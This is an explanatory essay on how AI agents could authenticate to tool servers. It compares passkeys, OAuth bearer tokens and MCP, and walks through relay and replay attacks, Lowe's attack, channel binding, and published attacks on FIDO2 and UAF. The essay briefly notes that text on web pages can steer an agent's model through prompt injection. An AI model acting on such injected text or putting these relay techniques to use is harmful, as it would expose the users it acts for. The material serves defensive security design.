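# Authenticating AI agents to tools and services: what the phishing resistance of passkeys suggests

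## Replay, relay and signed challenges

Authentication means checking that the party at the other end of a network connection is who it claims to be. On the web, that party has usually been a person with a password. Passkeys now replace many of those passwords. The user's phone or laptop keeps a private key made for one website and signs each login with it, and a fake copy of the website gets nothing it can use. AI agents now also open calendars, query databases and buy things on people's behalf, and services need a way to tell whose agent is calling. The passkey is an obvious design to borrow from. How much of it an agent can use depends on how it protects people against two old attacks on login protocols, replay and relay.

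### Booking a train

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a train at rail.example. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs it, opens network connections and executes the tool calls it writes. A company operates both on its own machines for Ana and many other customers. Her agent reaches rail.example through a tool server, a program that offers agents functions to call (here "find a train" and "buy a ticket") and passes the requests on to the railway's service.

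An agent and a tool server need a common format. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. When the MCP project released a new version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, a tool call is a single self-contained web request. It carries the name of the tool, the arguments, and a name the calling program gives for itself, such as "my-app", which any other program could also give.

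Since the name proves nothing, a tool server that needs to know who is calling has to require something better. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional. For servers that do it over the web, it adopts OAuth, a framework that lets an application use part of someone's account without learning the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft of OAuth's next version, gives the example of a money-management service that reads a customer's transactions at a bank. The customer logs in at the bank's own authorization server, which gives the service an access token, a string that stands for a limited permission. Similarly, Ana would log in once and approve access, and the runtime would then attach a token to every request it sends to the tool server.

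MCP clients send this token as a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, defined as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. It works like a cinema ticket. The token shows that somebody granted some access, but not that the program presenting it is Ana's agent.

### Two ways to borrow an identity

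An impostor somewhere on the route could try to get rail.example to accept it as Ana's agent. It might run a fake tool server that poses as the railway's, a lookalike website, or a real tool server advertised under its own name.

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, able to copy, alter, repeat and invent messages. They conceded that this view may seem extreme but called it "the only safe one" when designing authentication protocols. Their second assumption, which gets less attention, is that each honest party has a secure environment in which to compute. An agent's runtime might qualify as such an environment. The model is a weaker candidate because it reads pages written by strangers, some of which may contain text meant to steer it (prompt injection).

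An intruder of this kind has two basic attacks, replay and relay. In a replay, the intruder records a valid authentication message and sends it again later. In a relay, the intruder passes messages between two honest parties in real time, so that one of them authenticates the intruder.

A password fails against both replay and relay. It is the same at every login, so someone who captures it can use it later, and someone who receives it on a fake login page can immediately enter it on the real one. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent the relay, because it protects the password only on its way to the impostor. A stolen bearer token has the same two weaknesses until it expires. MCP limits the damage a little by requiring each server to check that a token was meant for it. A dishonest tool server therefore can't take a token it receives and use it at another server that makes this check.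 However, someone who steals a token on its way to the right server can still use it there.

One-time codes, the six digits from a phone app, resist replay but not relay. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (SP 800-63B-4), part of the digital identity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025, classes them as replay-resistant because the service accepts each code only once. But if a user types an unused code into a fake page, the impostor can submit it to the real site straight away.

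Suppose instead that rail.example sends a challenge c, a fresh random value, and the runtime signs it with a private key k. The runtime returns the signature, Sign(k, c), and rail.example uses the matching public key, which it already has on file, to check the signature against the challenge it just sent. NIST asks for challenges of at least 64 bits, long enough that the same one should almost never come up twice. An attacker who records the signature can't reuse it later, because it won't match the new challenge. The private key also never crosses the network.

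A relay attack still works, though. The impostor connects to rail.example, claims to be Ana's agent and receives c. It then presents c to the real agent as its own challenge. The agent's runtime signs c, the impostor passes the signature back, and rail.example finds a valid signature on a challenge it issued two seconds ago. The signature covers c, a random number that doesn't identify who asked the agent to sign it.

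### Seventeen years of an unnoticed relay

This weakness is easy to miss. The standard example is a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in the same 1978 paper. It lets two parties, A and B, authenticate each other using public keys. The full version has seven messages, but four of them only fetch the keys from a server. Below, E_B(...) is a message encrypted with B's public key so that only B can read it. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B generate for this one conversation.

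```
1.  A → B:   E_B(Na, A)
2.  B → A:   E_A(Na, Nb)
3.  A → B:   E_B(Nb)
```

A sends B a nonce, Na, and A's name. B returns Na to show that it could read the message, and adds its own nonce, Nb. A then returns Nb. Neither party signs anything, but each nonce serves as a challenge because only the holder of the right private key can decrypt it and send it back. At the end, B seems to have good reason to think it is talking to A, since only A could have read message 2.

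In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) showed that those grounds are not good enough. The intruder, I, is an ordinary user of the network with its own key pair, and the attack begins when A opens a normal conversation with I.

| Step | Route | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → I | `E_I(Na, A)` | A starts a session with I. |
| 2 | I → B, posing as A | `E_B(Na, A)` | I re-encrypts A's nonce for B. |
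| 3 | B → A, but I intercepts | `E_A(Na, Nb)` | B answers the supposed A. I cannot read the answer. |
| 4 | I → A | `E_A(Na, Nb)` | I forwards the answer unopened. |
| 5 | A → I | `E_I(Nb)` | A decrypts it and returns Nb, as the protocol requires. |
| 6 | I → B, posing as A | `E_B(Nb)` | B accepts I as A. |

The intruder I gets A to decrypt messages for it, without breaking any encryption or learning A's private key. By the end it knows both nonces, which others had suggested the parties could include in later messages to prove who sent them. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, the intruder can send it Na, Nb and an instruction to transfer £1000 from A's account to I's.

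A is talking to I, as it intended, and only B has a false belief. The attack therefore differs a little from ordinary phishing, in which the victim mistakes the impostor for somebody else. I think this version is more worrying for agents, which may deal with many tool servers in a day. For example, A could be Ana's agent, B could be rail.example, and I could be a tool server that offers weather forecasts. The attack works if the agent answers the weather server's challenges with the same key it uses for the railway, and it doesn't require a fake railway site.

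Lowe's repair adds one item to the second message, the name of the party that sent it:

```
2.  B → A:   E_A(B, Na, Nb)
```

At step 4 of the attack, A now expects a message containing I's name, finds B's instead, and stops. The attacker, I, cannot substitute its own name, because building E_A(I, Na, Nb) requires Nb, which I has only inside a message that A alone can open. Lowe presented the change as an instance of Martín Abadi and Roger Needham's design rule that a message should name any party whose identity matters to its meaning. In the 1995 paper, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, and he set aside attacks that exploit peculiarities of the encryption method.

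The name helps only if something compares it with the right value. In the repaired protocol, A's own software does this, using its reliable record of whom it meant to contact. An intruder who could tamper with that record could make the attack work again.

### What NIST counts as phishing-resistant

NIST's guidelines make this a requirement. NIST calls the party proving its identity the claimant and the party checking it the verifier. A phishing-resistant protocol must keep the claimant's secrets, and any valid login message the claimant produces, from reaching an impostor verifier "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". The requirement applies however the claimant reached the impostor, for example through a deceptive email or a doctored search result.

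The clause about vigilance rules out every scheme whose last line of defence is a person reading the address bar. One-time codes fail this test because nothing ties a hand-typed code to the session the user thinks it is for. NIST wrote the clause with people in mind, but it applies fairly directly to agents. If Ana's account is safe only if the model notices that a tool server's address looks wrong, the scheme relies on the vigilance of the claimant. An attacker can mislead a model with well-placed text, so the model is not obviously more reliable than a tired person.

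NIST recognises two ways to meet the requirement. One is verifier name binding, which cryptographically ties the login message to the verifier's name. The protocol must also authenticate that name. For a website, the name is its host name or a parent domain, but never something as broad as ".com". The claimant's device can sign the name together with the challenge, or keep a separate key for each name and choose the key by the name. NIST gives WebAuthn, the standard passkeys use, as an example of name binding. If the runtime signs the pair (c, weather.example), the signature is useless at rail.example, however fast the impostor relays it.

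Channel binding instead ties the login message to the encrypted connection. Both ends derive an identifier for the connection from values they negotiate when setting it up, and the claimant signs that identifier along with the challenge. A relay involves two connections, one from the claimant to the impostor and another from the impostor to the real service. The claimant signs the identifier of the first connection, which does not match that of the second, so the service rejects the signature. The smart cards that US government staff use to log in work this way.

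NIST accepts both methods but ranks channel binding higher because it still works when a certificate is misissued or stolen. A browser knows that it has reached rail.example because the server presents a certificate for that name and proves that it holds the matching key. If a certificate authority issues such a certificate to an impostor, or the impostor steals the real one and its key, the impostor passes the name check and the claimant will sign for it. Channel binding still stops the attack, because the impostor's connections to the claimant and to the real server have different identifiers.

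The stronger method is also harder to deploy, because the encrypted connection often ends before it reaches the service. For instance, MCP's July release puts the tool's name in a request header so that a gateway in front of the tool server can sort traffic by it. The gateway must decrypt the connection to read that header, so the channel that the client could sign for ends at the gateway rather than at the tool server.

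Designers under this sort of pressure tend to make the binding optional, which can undo it. In *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional*, Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025) examined UAF 1.2, a 2020 login standard from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that also produced the FIDO2 standards behind passkeys. UAF has the device sign a fresh challenge and offers several kinds of channel binding. The Alliance made them optional to encourage adoption and stay compatible with existing systems, and a server may continue even when it cannot verify a binding. Using a tool that searches all the essentially different ways a protocol can run, the researchers found that an attacker can move a server's challenge from one session into another and log in as the client. They demonstrated the attack on eBay's open-source UAF server, which was FIDO-certified but had no channel binding. They describe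 the flaw as the same one from 1978, a sensitive value with no cryptographic tie to its source.

When a person logs in with a passkey, the defence has three clear parts. The name is the website's domain, the channel is the browser's encrypted connection to it, and the trusted software is the browser, which takes the name from the connection and never asks the user for it. The parts are less clear in Ana's booking. Her agent talks to a tool server, but rail.example sells the ticket, and the runtime's connection ends at the tool server or at a gateway in front of it. Something has to supply the name to be signed, and it should not be the model. NIST's work on this is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper, published in February. When the claimant is an agent, what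 serves as the name, the channel and the trusted software?

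## How a passkey login works and why relaying it fails

When Ana logs in to rail.example herself, her browser supplies the name that her phone signs. The *Web Authentication* specification (2026), usually called WebAuthn, gives the rules for this. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for browsers and websites, made the current version, Level 3, a formal Recommendation on 25 August 2026.

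Besides Ana, a login involves a relying party, a client and an authenticator. The relying party is the service that checks the signature, here rail.example. It consists of a server and the script that its web page runs in Ana's browser. The client is the browser itself. The authenticator holds the private keys and signs with them. It can be a chip in a phone, a USB security key or an ordinary program. W3C also allows an authenticator that keeps its keys on a remote server.

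WebAuthn identifies a website in two ways. The origin is the scheme, host name and port of the page, such as https://rail.example. The relying party identifier, or RP ID, is a domain name alone. In W3C's example, a page at https://login.example.com:1337 may use the RP ID login.example.com or the broader example.com, but not m.login.example.com or com. The RP ID determines which key the authenticator may use, and the origin records which page made the request. With the broader RP ID, a company can use one passkey across several sites under the same domain.

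### Registration

Before Ana can log in with a passkey, she must create one, typically while logged in some other way. The railway's server sends a challenge, its RP ID, an identifier for Ana's account and a list of the signature algorithms it accepts. W3C recommends challenges of at least 16 bytes (128 bits), twice NIST's minimum. The server must generate the challenge in a trusted environment and should store it until registration is complete.

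The page's script passes all this to the browser by calling `navigator.credentials.create()`. Browsers offer this function only to pages loaded over a secure connection without errors. The script chooses most of the inputs but can't choose the origin, which the browser takes from its own record of the calling page. The browser also checks that the RP ID is the page's domain or a permitted parent of it.

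The authenticator normally asks Ana to confirm with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. It then generates a key pair and stores the private key under the RP ID and the account identifier. It returns the public key and a credential ID, a long, random-looking label the server can use later to refer to the key. It may also return an attestation, a signed statement about what kind of device holds the key.

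The server checks the challenge, the origin, the RP ID, the algorithm and, if the device matters, the attestation. It should also refuse a credential ID that some account already uses. Otherwise, an attacker who had learned Ana's credential ID and public key could register them under the attacker's own account. If the server let the new record replace the old one, Ana's next login could log her in to the attacker's account, where the attacker could read anything she saved.

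W3C acknowledges that registration is the weaker half of the design. An attestation can show that a genuine device made the key, but not that it was Ana's device. Someone who could tamper with the page during registration could substitute their own key. The protection against relays at login therefore depends on the right key having been registered.

### Login

Suppose the registration went well and Ana comes back a week later.

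1. The server generates a new challenge and sends it to the page, with the RP ID rail.example and, optionally, a list of the credential IDs it will accept.
2. The page's script passes the request to the browser by calling `navigator.credentials.get()`.
3. The browser compares the requested RP ID with the origin of the page. If they don't fit together, it returns an error and stops.
4. The browser writes a short text called the client data and computes its SHA-256 hash, a 32-byte fingerprint of the text.
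5. The browser sends the RP ID and the hash to the authenticator.
6. The authenticator sets aside every key filed under a different RP ID. If any keys remain, it asks Ana to pick one and confirm.
7. The authenticator writes its own short record, the authenticator data, adds the browser's hash to the end, and signs the result.
8. The browser hands the client data, the authenticator data and the signature to the script, which sends them to the server.

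For this login, the client data looks like this, with the challenge shortened:

```
{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"mJ4xT0...","origin":"https://rail.example","crossOrigin":false}
```

If k is the private key for rail.example, the signature is

```
Sign(k, authenticator data || SHA-256(client data))
```

where || means that one string of bytes follows the other. The authenticator data is usually 37 bytes long: 32 for a hash of the RP ID, one for a set of yes-or-no flags and four for a counter. No separator is necessary between the two parts, because the authenticator data indicates its own length and the hash always comes last.

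The authenticator receives only the hash of the client data, which saves work on small devices. As a result, it signs the origin without being able to read it. The signed fields have these authors and checks:

| Signed field | Who writes it | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Browser | It is "webauthn.get", so a registration message can't pass for a login |
| Challenge | Server generates it, browser copies it | It equals the challenge the server sent |
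| Origin | Browser | It is an origin the server expects |
| Cross-origin fields | Browser | If another site's page embedded this one, the server expected that |
| Hash of the RP ID | Authenticator, using the RP ID from the browser | It matches the server's own RP ID |
| Flags | Authenticator | A user was present and, if the server requires it, the device verified the user by PIN or biometrics |
| Counter | Authenticator | It has gone up since the last login, if the device uses one |

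The server also uses the credential ID to find the public key on file, checks that the key belongs to the right account, and verifies the signature. The authenticator doesn't sign the credential ID, but this is harmless because if an attacker swaps it, the server looks up the wrong public key and the signature check fails.

The counter is meant to detect copied keys. If two devices hold the same key, their counts will probably diverge, and eventually one will report a number no higher than the last one the server recorded. W3C calls this a signal rather than proof, since a faulty device or two logins processed out of order could have the same effect. The check may not work for many devices, because an authenticator without a counter always reports zero.

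The flag for user presence is stricter. WebAuthn requires a test of presence at every login, and the server must reject a response without the flag. This suits a person at a keyboard, but an agent booking a train for Ana at three in the morning would have to wake her or use a different kind of credential.

### The look-alike railway

Suppose an email leads Ana to rail-login.example, an impostor's copy of the railway's login page. As the page loads, the impostor's server starts its own login at rail.example, receives a genuine challenge and passes it to the copy in Ana's browser. If the login used only the signed challenge described in the previous section, the impostor would just have to wait for the signature. With a passkey, the relay fails at one of three points, depending on what the impostor tries.

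The fake page could simply request a signature for the RP ID rail.example. The browser compares that name with the page's own domain, rail-login.example, and returns a security error because rail.example is neither the same domain nor a parent of it. Ana's phone never receives a request. A convincing page or a similar-looking name makes no difference, because the browser compares the names character by character.

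The fake page can instead ask for a signature under its own name, rail-login.example, which the browser allows. The authenticator then searches for keys filed under that name. Ana never registered there, so it finds none and returns an error. She can't choose her railway passkey instead, even if she is tired or in a hurry, because the authenticator removes it from the list before prompting her.

Finally, suppose the authenticator is faulty and signs with the railway key anyway. The browser has already written https://rail-login.example into the client data. If the impostor forwards this text unchanged, the real server rejects the login because the origin is not its own. If the impostor edits the text, the signature no longer verifies, because it covers a hash of the original. W3C requires servers to check the origin and describes this as an extra layer of protection against this kind of faulty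 authenticator.

A one-time code would get through the same relay, because its digits are the same whichever page asks for them.

The passkey also defeats the version of the attack that Lowe found, in which the dishonest party uses its real name and the victim intends to deal with it. Suppose Ana has a passkey at weather.example, and the site's operator forwards her a challenge from the railway. Her browser and phone will sign the challenge because she really is logging in to weather.example, but they will sign it with her weather.example key and under that site's name. The railway will reject the signature because it has no such key on file for her.

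### How much depends on the browser

These three obstacles all depend on the browser. The authenticator compares the name on the key with a name that the browser sent, and the server reads an origin that the browser wrote. If either the authenticator or the server does its check incorrectly, the other can still stop the relay, and so can the browser. However, a browser under the attacker's control could supply rail.example in both places and get a valid signature as soon as Ana touched the sensor.

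An agent's runtime would have to do the browser's job, so it would need the same degree of trust. Distance is also a problem, because W3C generally assumes that a separate authenticator, such as a security key, is physically close to the client and communicates with it directly. If a third party carries the messages between them, the client has to trust that party to enforce the limits on each key. W3C warns that if the third party fails to do so, a malicious site could get signatures valid at other sites. W3C also notes that people can be tricked into approving requests that someone else started remotely. A runtime in a company's data centre that requests signatures from Ana's phone would probably raise both concerns.

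Even when the browser and authenticator work properly, the server's check of the origin matters if an attacker gains control of a subdomain. If the railway once ran a promotion at old.rail.example and somebody else now controls that address, a page there may request the RP ID rail.example, because this is a parent of its own domain. The browser allows the request, and the authenticator finds Ana's key and returns a valid signature. Only the origin in the client data, https://old.rail.example, reveals the attack. The railway will catch it if its server accepts only the exact origins where it expects logins, but not if it accepts every origin that ends in rail.example. W3C leaves the method of comparison to the server.

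A relying party can also widen the set of names on purpose. A company that owns both example.com and example.co.uk can't cover them with one RP ID, because neither is a parent of the other. WebAuthn lets it publish a list of related origins at a fixed address on its main domain. When the requested RP ID doesn't fit the page, a browser with this feature fetches the list over a secure connection and refuses if the page's origin isn't listed. In the relay above, rail-login.example wouldn't be on the railway's list, so the browser would refuse. But whoever controls that file can add sites that may use the company's passkeys.

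Passkeys rely entirely on the site's domain name and don't use channel binding, which NIST ranks higher. WebAuthn's first two levels included an optional field for Token Binding, a scheme for tying a login to the encrypted connection. Level 3 reserves the field only to prevent its reuse for something else, and W3C doesn't expect anyone to use it. A relay by an impostor with a misissued or stolen certificate would therefore still succeed.

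### A sister protocol without the binding

The name check can fail, then, either because an attacker holds a subdomain or because a server skips a step. It would be useful to know how well a channel binding would do as a second line of defence. The study of UAF by Golaszewski and colleagues gives some idea. UAF's messages resemble WebAuthn's. The server sends a challenge c and an identifier for the service, appId. The client combines them into a single "final challenge", fc, and the authenticator signs it with a random number n and a counter:

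```
fc = hash(appId, c, facetId, tlsData)
s  = Sign(k, (fc, n, counter))
```

The appId serves roughly the same purpose as the RP ID. The facetId covers services that have several valid identities, and tlsData is an optional entry for a channel binding. Golaszewski and colleagues assumed that the attacker could spoof the appId, because it is public and the FIDO Alliance acknowledges that attack. Their analysis therefore shows what happens when only tlsData protects the login.

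They modelled the options under different versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In TLS 1.2 with RSA key exchange, the client alone picks the secret from which both sides derive their keys, whereas with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, both sides contribute fresh random values. They also tested TLS-exporter, a newer binding that UAF doesn't officially support. It uses a value derived from the keys of a single TLS session. For each combination, they checked whether a server that accepted a login could be sure that the client was taking part in the same session.

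| What the client ties the challenge to | TLS 1.2, RSA | TLS 1.2, Diffie-Hellman | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| A key pair that the client made (token binding or channel ID) | No | No | Not modelled |
| The server's certificate, or a hash of it | No | Yes | Not modelled |
| Keys of this TLS session (TLS-exporter) | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes |

The client's guarantees held in every case, even in a baseline model with plain passwords, but an attacker can fool the server. A key pair that the client generates isn't enough protection, because the server has no way to check whether the attacker also knows the secret or whether the client uses it in other sessions. Tying the challenge to the server's certificate works under Diffie-Hellman because this identifies the authenticated server and both sides contribute fresh values. Under RSA, an attacker who learns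 or guesses the client's secret can forge the binding.

So most forms of channel binding that UAF offered would not have stopped the relay. Whether channel binding deserves NIST's higher ranking seems to depend heavily on which binding a designer picks. Even binding to the server's certificate ties the login only to the server, not to a particular connection. Golaszewski and colleagues give the example of a client with two sessions open at the same investment bank, each for a different trade. An attacker might swap the challenges and signed answers between the sessions to reverse the order of the trades, although the authenticator's counter could prevent this.

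To demonstrate the attack, the team wrote a small Python client with dummy authenticators, and a malicious server that sat between the client and eBay's open-source UAF server. First, an honest user tries to register an authenticator with the malicious server. The attacker starts a registration at the real server at the same time, passes that server's challenge to the user and submits the signed response as its own. The real server now has the user's public key. The attacker then relays a login challenge in the same way, and the real server logs the attacker in.

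The demonstration assumed that the user willingly contacts the attacker's server, that a legitimate server is on the network, that the attacker controls a subdomain of the legitimate server's address, and that the client adds no channel binding. Control of a subdomain is the hardest of these conditions to meet. It is also the weak point in the old.rail.example case, where a WebAuthn server could still catch the attack by checking the exact origin.

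The eBay server would not have caught it because, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, the server verified the authenticator's signature but never checked the contents of the final challenge, which they call an "egregious omission". The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence about the UAF standard than the formal models are, since any binding is useless if the server doesn't check it. It does show that a server can pass FIDO certification without checking those contents. The team notified the maintainers in August 2023 and got no answer, and eBay appears to have abandoned the software.

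The team recommends that UAF require channel binding where such relays matter, that servers reject any binding they can't verify, and that applications consider TLS 1.3 with TLS-exporter. The second recommendation would be awkward for companies that inspect their own traffic, because their proxies end the encrypted connection before it reaches the server, just as a gateway in front of a tool server does. For these companies, UAF lets a server accept a binding to the proxy instead.

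Golaszewski and colleagues didn't model WebAuthn, although they consider attacks on UAF relevant to it. They describe an earlier formal analysis by Pereira, Rochet and Wiedling of U2F, another of the FIDO Alliance's older protocols. That analysis left out channel binding completely and found that U2F meets its authentication goals as long as the client verifies the appId it receives. So checking the name is probably enough to protect a login without channel binding, provided that honest software does the checking and the attacker can't obtain a name that passes.

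### What the proofs assume

Cryptographers have tried to prove the same thing for WebAuthn. They define a game in which an attacker controls the messages and wins if a server accepts a login it should have refused. They then show that any attacker who wins regularly could also break one of the underlying cryptographic tools. *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2021) gave the first such proof for FIDO2, which combines WebAuthn with CTAP2, the protocol a browser uses to talk to an authenticator.

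For WebAuthn, the result is roughly that whenever a server completes a login, exactly one session on an authenticator matches it, and that authenticator earlier registered the key with that server. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key or find two inputs with the same hash. An attacker who could find two such inputs could get a signature on one set of client data and present it with another. It also assumes that the authenticator is tamper-proof and that the server knows an attestation key unique to that authenticator.

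This guarantee alone doesn't rule out a relay, because a signed message that an impostor carries unchanged from Ana's phone to rail.example still comes from Ana's phone. The relay fails because of an additional assumption that the browser has an authenticated connection to the server, as TLS provides. Under that assumption, Barbosa and colleagues prove the stronger result that the server and authenticator authenticate each other. If Ana also registered through an honest browser, all her later logins through honest browsers go to the right server. If she types her PIN into a corrupted browser, that browser can log in as her until the authenticator next powers down.

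The result for CTAP2 was weaker. Barbosa and colleagues defined four levels of security for the link between browser and authenticator, and could prove only that CTAP2 meets the weakest. When the two first connect, they agree on a key without either proving its identity, so an attacker between them could interfere. The proof has to assume that no such attacker is active at that moment. The researchers later corrected their proofs and revised their model of the combined system, most recently in May 2022.

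In *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*, Bindel, Cremers and Zhao extended the analysis to newer versions of both protocols. Their models cover the case where the authenticator provides no attestation, which is closer to how many websites use passkeys. For registration, though, they assumed an attacker who only listens.

*Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2025) discusses "rogue key" attacks that other researchers had demonstrated on USB security keys. Simple malware, running without administrator rights, wraps the system library that the browser uses to communicate with the security key. It waits for the last message of a registration and replaces the new public key with one of the attacker's. The uncompromised browser, working correctly, then sends the attacker's key to the server.

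This attack is consistent with the earlier proofs because each of them excluded it. The 2021 proof assumed that every device had a unique attestation key, known to the server in advance. In practice, devices either provide no attestation or share one attestation key across a large batch, since a unique key would let websites track people. With a shared key, an attacker can use a genuine device from the same batch. Bindel and colleagues excluded the attack by assuming the attacker was passive during registration. A further analysis covered only WebAuthn, and so left out the link where the attack takes place.

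Barbosa and colleagues gave a new proof of weaker guarantees for FIDO2 as it stands. A server that accepts a login can be sure that the authenticator which created the key took part, but not that it was connected to the browser Ana was using. They also propose a small change to CTAP2, in which the authenticator adds a code to each response that only its paired browser can check. They prove that, with this change, the protocol resists rogue key attacks as long as the browser is honest.

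Their analysis covered WebAuthn 2 and a working draft of Level 3, and they found that the draft's new features left the cryptographic core unchanged. The proofs should therefore largely apply to the current standard, but they do not cover a compromised computer. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) summarises earlier work in which researchers proved the protocol secure against attackers on the network but also showed that it is not provably secure against malware.

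## How accounts with passkeys are still taken over

An attacker can get into an account that has a passkey without forging a signature if any one of the conditions that protect the account fails. The security proofs assume some of these conditions, such as an honest browser and an authentic connection. Others are outside the proofs, such as what the website does when a user loses their phone.

### Trusting the wrong certificate

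Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two working attacks in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. Both required prior access to the victim's computer.

The first attack compromises the key when the victim creates it. The researchers modified KeePassXC, a password manager that can also act as an authenticator, so that it registered a key pair the attacker had prepared instead of generating a new one. The attacker first had to replace the program on the victim's computer with this version. Once the victim had added a passkey to a Google account, the attacker could log in with a copy of the private key. The name check does not stop this attack, because the attacker visits the real site and signs for its real name.

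The second attack was a relay against linear.app, a real website. The attacker had added its own certificate authority to those the victim's Firefox browser trusted. The attacker was also on the victim's local network and could redirect the victim's traffic to its own server. When the victim opened linear.app, the browser reached the attacker's server, which presented a certificate for linear.app from an authority the browser trusted. The victim approved the login, the attacker's server passed the signed challenge to the real server, and the real server let the attacker in.

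Binding a passkey to a domain name can't detect an impostor whose certificate for that name the browser accepts. In this attack, the browser loaded a page at linear.app, the authenticator found the passkey registered for linear.app, and the server received client data that named its own origin, so the name was correct at every step.

The researchers carried out the relay by hand, using a bare page that offered only a passkey login, and the victim's network had no defence against the redirection. They conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". That seems fair, because someone who can edit a browser's list of trusted certificate authorities can usually find an easier way to do harm.

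An agent's runtime may be more vulnerable if it runs on the network of a company that inspects its own traffic. Such companies make their machines trust the certificate authority of the proxy that decrypts the traffic. That authority can issue certificates for any domain name, so whoever controls the proxy could carry out the linear.app attack without tampering with the runtime.

### The binding that browsers dropped

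Channel binding should have stopped the relay to linear.app, because the victim's connection ended at the impostor rather than the real server. It would not have stopped the KeePassXC attack, in which the attacker holds the key and opens its own connection.

Browsers once had a way to do this. In *Token Binding over HTTP*, Popov, Nystroem and colleagues (2018) specified how a server could tie cookies and OAuth tokens to the encrypted connection. The browser kept a secret key for each site and proved it held the key when connecting. WebAuthn had a field for the result, and in *Tech Note Token Binding* the FIDO Alliance looked forward to adoption wide enough to make Token Binding mandatory.

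In 2018 a developer on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gave notice that the project would remove its code for Token Binding, which ties cookies to the browser that received them. The code had sat behind an optional setting for over two years, and fewer than 0.01% of secure requests had tried to use it. The developer weighed the security benefit against the work of building and maintaining the feature, the risk of breaking websites and the lack of adoption. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the decision said that malware on the user's machine, the threat people most often cited for Token Binding, was outside Chrome's threat model. Browser extensions and developer tools also expected cookies to work for whoever held them.

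Several people objected. One argued that the feature was most valuable for access tokens, because it let a service check that a request came from the client and not from another service that accepts the same token. Ana's situation is similar if one of her agent's tool servers is dishonest.

Microsoft kept the feature in its Edge browser for longer. text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), by a Microsoft manager who had worked on Edge's networking, describes the practical obstacles:

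- Chromium had stored the secret keys in an ordinary file next to the cookies, so malware could copy both.
- The obvious alternative was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds keys and won't release them. Some of these chips were so slow that pages could take dozens of seconds longer to load.
- Many web servers didn't support Token Binding.
- It didn't work through proxies that intercept encrypted traffic, and those are most common in the heavily regulated companies that wanted it most.

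Edge moved the keys to a protected area of Windows 10 and enabled Token Binding only for domains an administrator had listed. It later removed the feature too, in version 130.

Token Binding might not have protected the linear.app account. It relied on a key pair made by the client, the kind of binding that failed in the UAF study by Golaszewski and colleagues. An attacker with access to the victim's computer could perhaps have copied the secret from Chromium's file.

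### What a touch approves

An attacker can also tamper with the messages between the web page, the browser and the authenticator, without touching the certificates. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* tested this with malicious browser extensions, which can read and change these messages. In one attack, the victim logs in to an unimportant site on a borrowed computer. The extension secretly starts a second login at a site where the victim uses the same security key for a more valuable account. The victim touches the key, believing the request comes from the first site, and the attacker gets into the account at the second.

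As in the linear.app case, every name is correct. The signature names the valuable site, and the server there is right to accept it. The touch proves that a person was present, but not that they knew which login they were approving, because a simple security key has no screen to show it. The researchers point out that a strong password doesn't carry this risk if the victim never types it on the borrowed computer.

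They counted 105,381 extensions in Chrome's store, about half of the total, with enough permissions to carry out most of their attacks if someone took them over. Of these, 404 had more than a million users each. They found no extension carrying out these attacks. In two user studies, with 80 and 20 people, participants didn't detect the attacks from the error messages and emails that services currently send.

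The authenticator also doesn't check which program is sending it commands. In *CTRAPS*, Casagrande and Antonioli (2024) examined the commands that CTAP lets a client send to a security key. An attacker with a wireless reader nearby, or with an app on the victim's phone, could lock the key, track its owner or erase every credential on it. An attacker positioned between the browser and the key could also swap one command for another, so that a user who thought they were logging in was deleting their passkeys. The attacks worked on six authenticators from Yubico, Feitian, SoloKeys and Google.

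Erasing a passkey locks the owner out but doesn't give the attacker access. It may still help the attacker by pushing the owner towards account recovery, which is often less secure than the passkey.

Yubico fixed a bug in its firmware that leaked data, but the main flaws are in the protocol. To address these, Casagrande and Antonioli proposed eight changes, including authentication of the client and a separate PIN for destructive commands. Google gave their report a priority and a severity rating, and the two other manufacturers acknowledged it without comment. Casagrande and Antonioli's analysis went up to the draft of CTAP 2.2. The identity-standards blog self-issued notes that the FIDO Alliance has since published versions 2.2 and 2.3, so the results may not describe the newest devices.

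### Weaker ways in

Two of the attacks that Berladskyy and Aßmuth surveyed need neither a compromised computer nor an attacker close by, although they write that every attack needs one or the other. They rank both attacks as easy. In the first, a fake page claims that passkeys are unavailable and asks for the password. In the second, if the password alone is enough to log in, the attacker uses it to add their own passkey to the account. That passkey keeps working after the victim changes the password.

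These attacks work because most websites let people who lose their keys log in another way. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, checked the 100 most popular websites and found that 23 supported FIDO logins. Most of the 23 required users to set up a weaker method before FIDO, and all of them let users log in with a weaker method instead. The exception the researchers knew of was Google's optional Advanced Protection programme, which accepts only security keys at login.

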